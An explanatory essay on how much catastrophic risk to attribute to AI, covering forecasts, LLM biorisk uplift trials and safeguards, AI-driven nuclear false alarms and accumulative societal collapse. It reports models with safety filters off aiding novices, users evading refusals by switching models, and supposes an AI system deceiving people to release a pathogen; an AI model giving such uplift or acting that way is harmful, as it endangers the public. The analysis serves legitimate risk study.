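The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the forecasts against them. Participants had overestimated progress in climate technology and greatly underestimated progress in AI.

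The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

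The review therefore weakens the case for putting AI catastrophe at 2.13%, though it does not show that the experts' 12% was right. One of the main arguments for low forecasts was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, but 1% if AI able to replace human labour, or something equally transformative, existed by 2070. By their own reasoning, faster progress should mean a higher risk, so it would be a mistake to quote the 2022 ranking of nuclear weapons above AI as a current judgement.

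Forecasts on Metaculus moved in this direction. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubled from about 3% in June 2022 to about 6% in September 2023, while the estimate for engineered pathogens fell. More recently, users gave a 35% chance that the population will fall by 10% by 2100, on a question that counts a fall from any cause (Tamay 2018). They put AI's share of such catastrophes at 25%. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, four times the superforecasters' figure.

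Who answered and when evidently affected the figures more than the rule did. Being the principal cause is a stricter test than but-for causation, so the wording alone would have made the Metaculus figure the lower one. Metaculus forecasters also disagree widely. When 415 people had answered the question about AI's share, their forecasts showed a range from 10% to 50% around the same 25%. On whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, the central estimate was at one point 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%.

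Such figures can easily contradict each other, as they do on two other Metaculus questions. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the tournament's one-year rule and stands at 2%. An older question, on human extinction by 2100 from any cause (jzima, 2017), stands at 1%. A population of a few thousand is not quite extinct, but that difference seems unlikely to explain why the forecast for one cause is twice the forecast for all causes together. More likely, the gap arises because only 76 people answered the AI question, and they may be more worried than the average user. Forecasters also have little incentive to correct a forecast of extinction, since no one could collect the reward for getting it right.

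Some AI insiders now give much higher odds of extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The superforecasters put the odds of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%.

People in the field often call such an estimate "p(doom)", meaning the probability that AI causes a disaster on this scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the term only for extinction, while others include lesser outcomes. Hubinger at least named an outcome and a period. Most people who give a p(doom) also don't say what counts as AI causing the disaster, so two people who both say 10% may disagree about whether to include a nuclear war that began with a false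 warning from an AI system.

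## A pandemic made with an AI system's help

Suppose someone wants to start an epidemic but lacks the skill to make a pathogen. An AI system advises them, they succeed, and the disease kills hundreds of thousands of people. The attacker could not have done it without the AI system's help, but anyone sorting catastrophes by trigger would put the whole event under pandemics, because the trigger is a pathogen.

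### Experts' forecasts for 2028

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI might add to this risk. They surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters. Each participant estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Participants then repeated the estimate assuming AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026, and again with safeguards in place.

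| Assumption | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Under the AI safeguards, companies would keep their leading models' weights (the files needed to run a model) private and block users' attempts to trick the models into breaking their rules. The other safeguard would legally require DNA companies in major economies to check their customers and orders. Together these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the risk. That result depends on every leading developer complying, since one sufficiently capable model that anyone could download would undo much of the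 benefit.

AI has since gained the ability in the second row. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that WISH Pittsburgh reposted, and most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. In April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The institute thought AI had probably gained another of the abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

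The median expert's 1.5% forecast for 2028 looks more like a judgement about an imagined ability than a current estimate of the risk. Taken literally, it should apply now, unless companies and governments adopt the safeguards, but people asked about a hypothetical ability may picture a more dangerous world than the one in which it arrives. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 forecasters. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the virology test and the question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different people, however, and some may not have known about o3's score.

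### AI's share

By the 2025 study's figures, AI's attributable share of the risk is (1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5, or 80%. In a list sorted by trigger, all 1.5 points go under pathogens and none under AI. A reader who saw the pathogen row grow from 0.3 to 1.5 points would naturally look to biology for the reason, although in this scenario the change is in AI.

The 0.3% overstates the risk without AI, because participants gave it before making any assumptions, so it includes some chance that AI would reach the ability in time. Suppose a forecaster thought that chance was 10%. Then 0.3 = 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × r, where r is the risk without the ability. That makes r about 0.17% and AI's share of the 1.5% risk about 89%.

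It is also unclear which of AI's abilities account for the 80% share. The 1.5% is the risk people would expect if they learned that AI had passed the test, and AI that good at virology would probably be good at other things too, such as planning. This doesn't affect a row labelled "AI", but a company that removed only the tested ability from its models should expect to remove less than 80% of the risk.

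Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, arrives at a similar share by multiplying six factors: the number of people with each level of training, the fraction who could make a virus, the fraction whom the authorities would stop, the fraction who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The model covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimates that AI able to coach attackers in both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added safeguards. AI's share of the risk would then be 85%. In the model, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because most of the newly able people have less training and Righetti assumes that people with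 less training are less likely to try.

The 1.0% estimate has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals the central estimate without AI. The two shares are also not independent evidence, because Righetti co-wrote both works and used data from a forecasting survey in the model.

Forecasters disagree about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, both from any cause and from AI directly. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial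 on their own. An epidemic that began with an AI system's advice fits the first argument well, so part of this dispute may be about which events to count as AI's rather than how likely they are.

### What uplift trials measure

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly describes it as how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. Uplift is a but-for test that gives a quantity instead of a yes or no. Nobody could observe what a real attacker would have managed without AI, but researchers can measure the average uplift in a trial by giving AI to one group chosen at random and withholding it from another.

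Until recently such trials were few and small. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one trial across seven AI companies. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without its model Claude. Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, with very different results.

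Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

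Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on five tasks chosen to resemble the work of making a virus. Everyone had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

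With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

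Each ratio gives an attributable share, which is the fraction of successes in the AI group that are due to AI. If AI makes success R times as likely, the share is 1 − 1/R. It is 76% for correct answers at the computer and 30% for success at a typical laboratory task. The interval for the laboratory share runs from below zero, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 62%.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by doing it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026),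 in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, likewise warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' inexperience. Although the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, it is therefore weak evidence about current ones.

Even a trial with a clear result covers only part of the chain. Reuel, Casper and colleagues argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that saying with confidence whether AI increases the risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. In the laboratory trial, the organizers supplied the building and materials, and participants did the steps as separate exercises. Participants didn't have to avoid the police or cause an epidemic, and they didn't need any desire to kill people. If AI doubled the chance of success at each of three steps in the chain, it would multiply the risk by eight, while a trial of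 one step would show only a doubling. But a large uplift at one step would not increase the risk if the attacker always failed at another.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others, a fivefold uplift. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a factor of about 2.3. That is what one would expect if novices now account for a third of the risk, since five times a third plus the remaining two thirds is about 2.3. The rest could come from trained biologists, governments and laboratory accidents, which the question also covered.

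The actual result changed the forecasts less. Before the trial ended, the forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. When 65 of them learned the true figures, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### An AI system that acts alone

In another chain, an AI system with a goal of its own makes a pathogen and releases it, and no human intends any harm. Williams, the lead author of the 2025 study, had suggested this chain as a possible reason for the biorisk experts' high forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

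The tournament's questions about biological attacks covered states and "non-state actors", which the organizers defined as individuals, groups or organizations with no direct official tie to a government. An AI system acting alone is arguably neither a state nor a non-state actor, and a pathogen it released deliberately would not obviously count as a laboratory escape. The victims would count towards the total for engineered pathogens but might not count under any of the questions about how a pathogen got out.

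Williams also suggested that participants might not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. This seems at least as likely, because only 14 biorisk experts took part, and the medians of such a small group can easily be inconsistent.

If both chains kill enough people to qualify, the forecasting rules treat them as follows.

| Rule | A person advised by AI | An AI system acting alone |
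|---|---|---|
| Tournament: pathogens | Yes | Yes |
| Tournament: AI | Yes, if the help came in the last year | Yes |
| Tournament: attack by a non-state actor | Yes | Probably not |
| Metaculus: AI as the principal cause | Unclear | Yes |
| Manifold: rogue AI | No | Yes |

The chains also differ in who is to blame. The advised attacker already had a motive, and the AI system supplied only the ability. Under the legal test in Moore's encyclopedia entry, the attacker's free choice might therefore break the link between the developer and the deaths. But if people commonly try to misuse such systems, the developer could still be like the driver who leaves a car unlocked in New York. When an AI system acts alone, no later human choice breaks the link.

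For now, an AI system would probably need people to do the physical work. NTI's *Risky Business* describes automated laboratories that may, within a decade, allow AI to do research without humans. Until then, the system might have to pay someone to do the work or deceive them into doing it. If the worker did not know what the work was for, those responsible for the system would still be to blame.

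### Who should own the risk

AI developers are the obvious people to hold responsible for the risk that AI adds, because they decide what their models will answer and can see what users ask. Some AI laws already count help with such weapons as a risk from AI. The 2023 paper *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* goes further and proposes making developers liable for all misuse that results from the spread of their models' weights and causes more than a set amount of damage.

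Anthropic provides an example of a safeguard on this side. In September 2026 it described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. The company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz cautioned in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The users were scientists, so trials with novices are weak evidence of how much Claude could have helped them.

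Gounder also quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who praised the company's work but pointed out that it was voluntary. No US policy requires developers to test their models for such dangers. Safeguards also don't always work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible military uses.

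Another weakness is that users can switch to another model. Gounder reports that when Claude refused to help one of the groups, the group turned to a different AI model with weaker safeguards. If two models could each provide the missing ability, removing only one would not change the outcome, as with the two huntsmen. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own model gave no uplift beyond what was already available. To measure what AI contributes, a tester has to compare people who have AI with people who have none, rather than one model with its rivals.

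Biosecurity bodies can act later in the chain of events. Some companies that make synthetic DNA already check their customers and orders voluntarily. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed requiring such checks on orders in the United States, including private ones, with mandatory reports when a customer fails them. These checks can work whether the customer learned from an AI system or at a university, so they also reduce the part of the risk that has nothing to do with AI, which an AI developer cannot do. They might also stop an order that an AI system placed for itself.

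In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus, removing AI's contribution would cut the risk by 76%, from 1.25% to 0.3%. Adopting safeguards on both sides would cut it by 68%, to 0.4%. These measures would probably prevent mostly the same epidemics, so it makes no sense to divide responsibility into percentages that add up to 100%. It would be better to hold developers responsible for what their models add and biosecurity bodies responsible for the checks on DNA, even though the two duties overlap.

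That works well when either a refusal by the AI system or a check by the DNA company would have been enough to stop an attack. If both safeguards fail, each failure passes the but-for test, so neither company can use the other's failure as an excuse.

The but-for test works badly when safeguards depend on each other. Suppose the AI company has to report suspicious users, and the DNA company has to compare its orders with those reports. If the AI company never reports anyone and the DNA company never checks, correcting either failure alone would change nothing, so neither passes the test. Following their usual practice in such cases, most courts would hold neither company liable. A government that relies on such cooperation should make one body accountable for the whole arrangement before anything goes wrong.

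## A war or collapse with AI early in the chain

AI can contribute to catastrophes that nobody wants, as well as to deliberate harm, such as when someone asks an AI system how to make a pathogen. In these unwanted catastrophes, AI plays a role early in a chain of events, and people eventually die from nuclear weapons or hunger. One such chain starts with a false warning and leads to nuclear war. In another, AI slowly weakens a society, which then collapses.

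### From AI to nuclear war

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

A false alarm can bring a country close to war without AI, so AI's contribution is only what it adds to that older risk. It could add to the risk by giving leaders false information, leaving them less time to decide, or making a country fear that its nuclear weapons will soon be useless against a rival with advanced AI.

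No country has detected a real nuclear missile attack, so developers of an AI warning system would have to train it largely on simulations. It could misread something they had not thought to simulate. An enemy might also tamper with the training data, and a little bad data can do a lot of damage. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites a medical example in which adding 8% of faulty data to the training of a system that recommends drug doses could change the dose by more than 75% for half of the patients. A military system would presumably have better protection.

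A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. A leader who wants to launch before the warheads land may have only minutes to decide. AI could cut that time further by speeding up attacks, or by leading each side to expect faster attacks and prepare a faster reply. There might then be no time for anyone to doubt a warning as Petrov did. But AI might also give leaders more time by analysing launches sooner.

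In the example of the AI race, fear of a rival's AI drives the war. A country may worry that AI will help an enemy find its missile submarines, or that it will give the enemy overwhelming power of every kind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. If leaders believe that whoever controls AGI will dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring such dominance, but the belief would be enough to start a war. AI could therefore cause a war without malfunctioning, and even before anyone had built the system that leaders feared.

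Supporters of racing argue that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is dangerous even for the likely winner, partly because it makes nuclear relations less stable. If they are right, slowing the race is in each country's own interest, and there is more hope of breaking the chain early.

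Official commitments mainly concern a different danger, that a machine might launch nuclear weapons on its own. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision itself. These promises are worth having, but an officer could pass on a false AI warning in good faith, and the president could then order a launch, without breaking either one. They also don't give anyone more time to decide, and they do little to calm fears about a rival's AI.

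An AI warning system could raise or lower the risk of war compared with the system it replaced. Suppose the old system produces a serious false alarm once in 20 years, and leaders would launch in response to 1 in 100 of them. The risk of war is then 2 in 4,000 a year. Suppose the AI system halves the number of false alarms, but leaders trust it more and have less time to check, so they would launch in response to 3 in 100. The risk rises to 3 in 4,000 a year, and one third of this new risk is attributable to AI.

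If a war started this way, investigators would probably find that it would not have happened without the AI system's error. But going back to the old system would cut the yearly risk by only a third, because that system also makes errors. If leaders launched in response to fewer than 2 in 100 of the AI system's false alarms, AI would have made the world safer, even though every war that began with a false alarm would begin with an AI error. Someone can therefore blame AI for a particular war and still think that AI reduced the risk.

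### Which link people pick

In *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) tested which event people choose as the cause when a chain of events ends badly. People tend to prefer the more recent cause when the events are purely physical, but when the earlier cause was a human act, they traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that act.

*Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four earlier experiments by the same researchers on chains ending in harm such as a forest fire. People rated voluntary acts as better explanations than physical causes. Their beliefs about how far society could control each kind of cause accounted for this preference, while how much each cause had raised the probability of the harm generally did not predict it. In the 2010 experiments, the preference also depended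 partly on whether people thought a cause was sufficient to produce the outcome.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Hilton and others in which people preferred an intentional act to an unintentional one as an explanation, and an unintentional act to a natural event. If people think of a false AI warning as an equipment fault, they will probably name a human decision as the cause instead, such as the launch order that followed or the earlier decision to rely on the system.

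The evidence is mixed on whether people tend to pick earlier or later human acts as the cause of an outcome. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, told participants about two employees, Alice and Zoe, whose computer sent an empty email whenever both were logged in. When they logged in at the same time, 81.5% of participants said both caused the email. When Alice logged in first, only 42.5% said both did, and 40% named Zoe alone. This preference for the later person almost disappeared when only the earlier one had broken a rule.

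Alice's logging in did not make Zoe log in, whereas a false warning does lead to a launch order. That difference seems to affect which event people see as the main cause. *Infants' Perception of Causal Chains* found that 15-month-olds treated the first action as the main cause of the outcome if it had set off the second, but treated the second as the main cause if the two were independent. Adults responded similarly.

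*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) asked 90 people about a man who instructs a hired attacker, who then kills a woman. On average, they gave the attacker 58% of the causal responsibility and the instigator 42%. In another version, the woman survives with a damaged leg, which later makes her fall downstairs and die. Participants rated both men as somewhat less responsible in this version, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

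In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) replaced one of the two people with an AI system. Participants in Britain and the United States read about hacked bank accounts and rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the losses.

| Who did what | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human tells an AI system to hack the accounts, and it does | 82 | 62 |
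| An AI system tells a human to hack the accounts, and the human does | 83 | 57 |
| A human asks an AI system to make money, and it chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |

When a human and an AI system both took part in a plan to hack the accounts, people saw the human as the main cause whether the human acted first or last. They held the AI system mainly responsible only when it had chosen the crime itself. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed.

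A launch order after a false warning most resembles the second row, which suggests that people would see the leader as the main cause. But the hacker knows that hacking is a crime, while the leader believes that missiles are on the way. As Cheung and colleagues explain, a later act breaks the legal chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed. The launch order is deliberate but not informed, so by that standard it would not excuse whoever put a badly tested warning system into service. None of these experiments involved a person misled by an AI system. The public would probably blame the leader most and the system's developers and buyers next, but that is a guess based on stories about much smaller crimes.

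Keeping a human in control of nuclear weapons is the right policy, but it also means that a human will make the last decision before any nuclear war, and people tend to pick that kind of link in the chain as the cause. After such a war, or a near miss, investigators would have to make a deliberate effort to find out what AI had contributed.

### Slow damage and a last shock

AI could also do its damage over many years. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent system that could reach almost every part of society at once seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems begin in particular sectors, then spread and make one another worse. They gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse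 from which it cannot recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has worn away trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

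The trigger in this story is an AI-driven attack, so a list sorted by trigger might still put the collapse under AI. If a solar storm had knocked out the same power grids, the list would put the collapse under natural disasters, even though a healthier society would have survived the storm. A forecasting rule that looks back only one year could also miss damage that AI had done earlier.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a storm during some period. A healthy society hit by the storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing, and a weakened one has a 1 in 20 chance. The weakening raises the risk of collapse from 0.05% to 2.5%, so the weakening's attributable share is 98%. AI may account for only part of that share. If other pressures alone would have raised the chance of collapse after a storm to 1 in 50, the risk without AI would be 1%, and AI's share would be (2.5 − 1) ÷ 2.5, or 60%.

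Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but not that the world could never recover from one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own argument, including the failure to recover. They add that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave some able to adapt. The case for accumulative risk is therefore stronger for a catastrophe that kills very many people than for one that permanently ends humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

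Another complaint is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. The most advanced AI would still need centralized control. The proposal is sensible, but the monitors would need to know how much damage is too much, and she leaves setting those thresholds to later work.

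### A map of indirect effects

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of how AI that already existed in 2022, or was clearly on its way, could add to existential risks that others had identified. They did not assume that anyone would build AGI. The arrows run from AI to its effects on social media, cybersecurity and relations between states, companies and citizens, and from those effects to the risks.

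On the path to nuclear war, an AI arms race raises tension between states, which makes a war between great powers more likely, and such a war could become nuclear. Cyberattacks add to the tension, as does any change in how well each side can spy on the other. On a separate path, social media leads to political division, which leaves governments unable to agree on how to respond to any danger. In a pandemic, false information online can also persuade people to refuse vaccines. One direct arrow runs from AI to environmental damage, representing the energy that companies use to train AI models.

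AI's effect on relations between states bears on five of the six dangers in the diagram, so Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest it deserves particular attention. But they call such conclusions speculative at best, because the arrows do not show the size of an effect. The evidence behind the arrows also varies. Researchers had documented the spread of AI surveillance and online disinformation by 2022, while the step from an AI race to a nuclear first strike was conjecture. The diagram also largely leaves out AI's benefits, such as help in detecting cyberattacks, so it cannot show whether AI raises any of these risks overall.

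Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls harms of this kind "second-order" risks, or unintended consequences of AI's more immediate effects. For example, if AI puts many people out of work, the resulting political instability is a second-order effect. Chin argues that tracing the steps from a hazard to the harm helps people find where to intervene. In the solar storm example, installing backup power might be a cheaper way to prevent a collapse than repairing public trust.

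### Is AI then a cause of everything?

If a diagram can connect today's AI to nearly every known danger, the heading "AI" may soon cover every catastrophe and stop being useful. In *Of humean bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) quotes David Lewis, who applied the same reasoning to his own life and was sure that he had "caused ever so many people to die", because long chains of dependence linked his acts to their deaths.

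The law avoids this result by ignoring consequences that are remote enough. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of a match that ignites rum aboard a ship. The ship is lost, its insurer suffers a heavy loss, and an insurance executive kills himself. People are less inclined to call the match a cause of his death than to call the insurer's loss one, partly because the match led to his death only with the help of more unusual circumstances, such as the rum. Someone compiling a list of risks could use one of several tests to separate AI's serious contributions from its trivial ones.

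The but-for test alone cannot settle whether to file a war or collapse under AI, since even the discovery of uranium passes it for a nuclear war. If two leaders quarrel at a meeting that a chatbot arranged and their countries later go to war, they might have got on well had they met on another day, but nobody would learn anything from filing the war under AI. Several kinds of damage could also together bring down a society although none of them passes the test, as with the people pushing the bus over the cliff.

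A better test is how much AI raised the probability of the catastrophe. *Crediting Causality* (Spellman, 1997) proposed that people already judge events in a chain this way, by how much each changed the probability of the outcome given what had already happened. A compiler might require that AI at least double the risk, equivalent to an attributable share of at least 50%. That excludes the chatbot, because arranging a meeting does not generally make war more likely.

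But a threshold can miss harm that comes in small pieces. If five uses of AI each multiply the risk of collapse by 1.2, together they multiply it by about 2.5, though none comes close to doubling it alone. The compiler would have to assess them as a group, which brings back Levine's problem that a broader definition gives a larger share. The compiler also has to compare AI with something specific, such as the warning system it replaced, because "a world without AI" is too vague to estimate.

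The increase should also hold when circumstances change slightly. Nagel and Stephan (2016), in *Explanations in Causal Chains*, showed people a chain in which A led to B and B led to C. People first judged A crucial to explaining C, but judged it less crucial after learning that the chain failed in other similar cases. By this standard, a race that would make war more likely between many pairs of rivals explains a war better than a race that led to war only because of a particular minister's temper.

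A compiler could also ask whether changing AI would be the best way to break the chain. People chose causes in a similar way in McClure and colleagues' experiments, where control mattered more than probability. This test is right for deciding how to spend money but poor for counting catastrophes by cause. If engineers invented a cheap sensor that caught every false alarm, AI would no longer count as "the cause" of wars that began with false warnings, including those that had already happened.

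With the illustrative figures used for each chain, the tests give these results.

| Chain | Would it have been unlikely without AI? | Did AI at least double the risk? | Is AI the best place to break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False AI warning, then a launch | Yes, for that particular war | No, it raised the risk by half | Perhaps not, if independent sensors are cheaper |
| AI race, then nuclear war | Yes | Yes, from 1% to 4% | Yes, if the rivals can agree to slow down |
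| AI weakens society, then a solar storm | Partly, since AI's share is 60% | Yes, from 1% to 2.5% | Perhaps not, if backup power is cheaper |
| Chatbot arranges a meeting, then war | Possibly | No | No |

The increase in probability is the best of these tests for what belongs on a list of AI's contributions, because it excludes the chatbot but still includes slow damage. The doubling threshold is too high, though, because it would exclude the AI warning system, which accounts for a third of the risk of war by false alarm. A compiler would do better to set a low threshold and print beside each entry the estimated increase and what AI is being compared with.

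## Climate change as a cause and as a contributor

Most of the ways AI might weaken a society are still predictions, whereas climate change is already under way. Researchers have argued for years about which catastrophes it could cause, and much of the argument is about how far along the chain of effects to count. The direct effects of warming include deaths from heat, floods and failed harvests. The indirect effects come from how people respond, above all war. Someone who counts only the direct effects will rank climate change near the bottom of a list of threats to human survival. Including the indirect effects adds many more routes to catastrophe, with much less evidence about each.

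### The direct estimates

In his table, Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. According to Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Ord reached this figure by roughly estimating the direct effects and concluding that they would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Kemp objects that humanity could die out even if the planet were still partly habitable. He also thinks the number is largely baseless, because even the best forecasters of world events have little accuracy more than a year ahead.

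John Halstead examined the question at much greater length in a report of more than 400 pages for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In its summary, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), he says he built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. The most plausible route is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming causes further warming until the oceans evaporate. In models, this takes at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with about 415 when he wrote, and he thinks there is too little recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. The Earth has also been 17°C warmer several times, and life survived.

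He thinks extreme warming has become less likely too. Policies once seemed to be leading to warming of about 4°C above pre-industrial temperatures. By 2022 the most likely outcome was about 2.7°C, with roughly a 5% chance of 4°C.

An estimate as low as 1 in 100,000 leaves little room for the models to be wrong. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had missed an important mechanism, and a 1 in 20 chance that it would be fatal, that alone would make the risk 1 in 20,000. Even so, the direct risk of extinction looks small.

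The risk of a lesser catastrophe is higher. In the Metaculus readings quoted earlier, forecasters gave climate change and geoengineering together a 6% share of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Multiplying that share by the site's later 35% forecast for any such catastrophe by 2100 gives a risk of about 2%, a rough figure because the readings come from different dates.

### From warming to famine and war

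Beard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, argued that researchers should also study climate change's indirect effects. They described "death spirals" in which failing ecosystems and failing societies make each other worse. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, turned the idea into a research programme. They expect the main causes of death to be hunger, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals.

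The proposed chain from climate change to catastrophe usually starts with food. In the four regions that grow the most maize, the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Poor harvests in several regions at once would raise prices worldwide. Governments often respond by restricting exports, which usually raises prices further (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*).

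Unrest and conflict come next, especially where governments are already weak. Kemp and colleagues estimate that by about 2070, with fairly high emissions and population growth, 2 billion people could live in places with an average temperature above 29°C, up from about 30 million now. Many of the places that would become this hot are in politically fragile countries.

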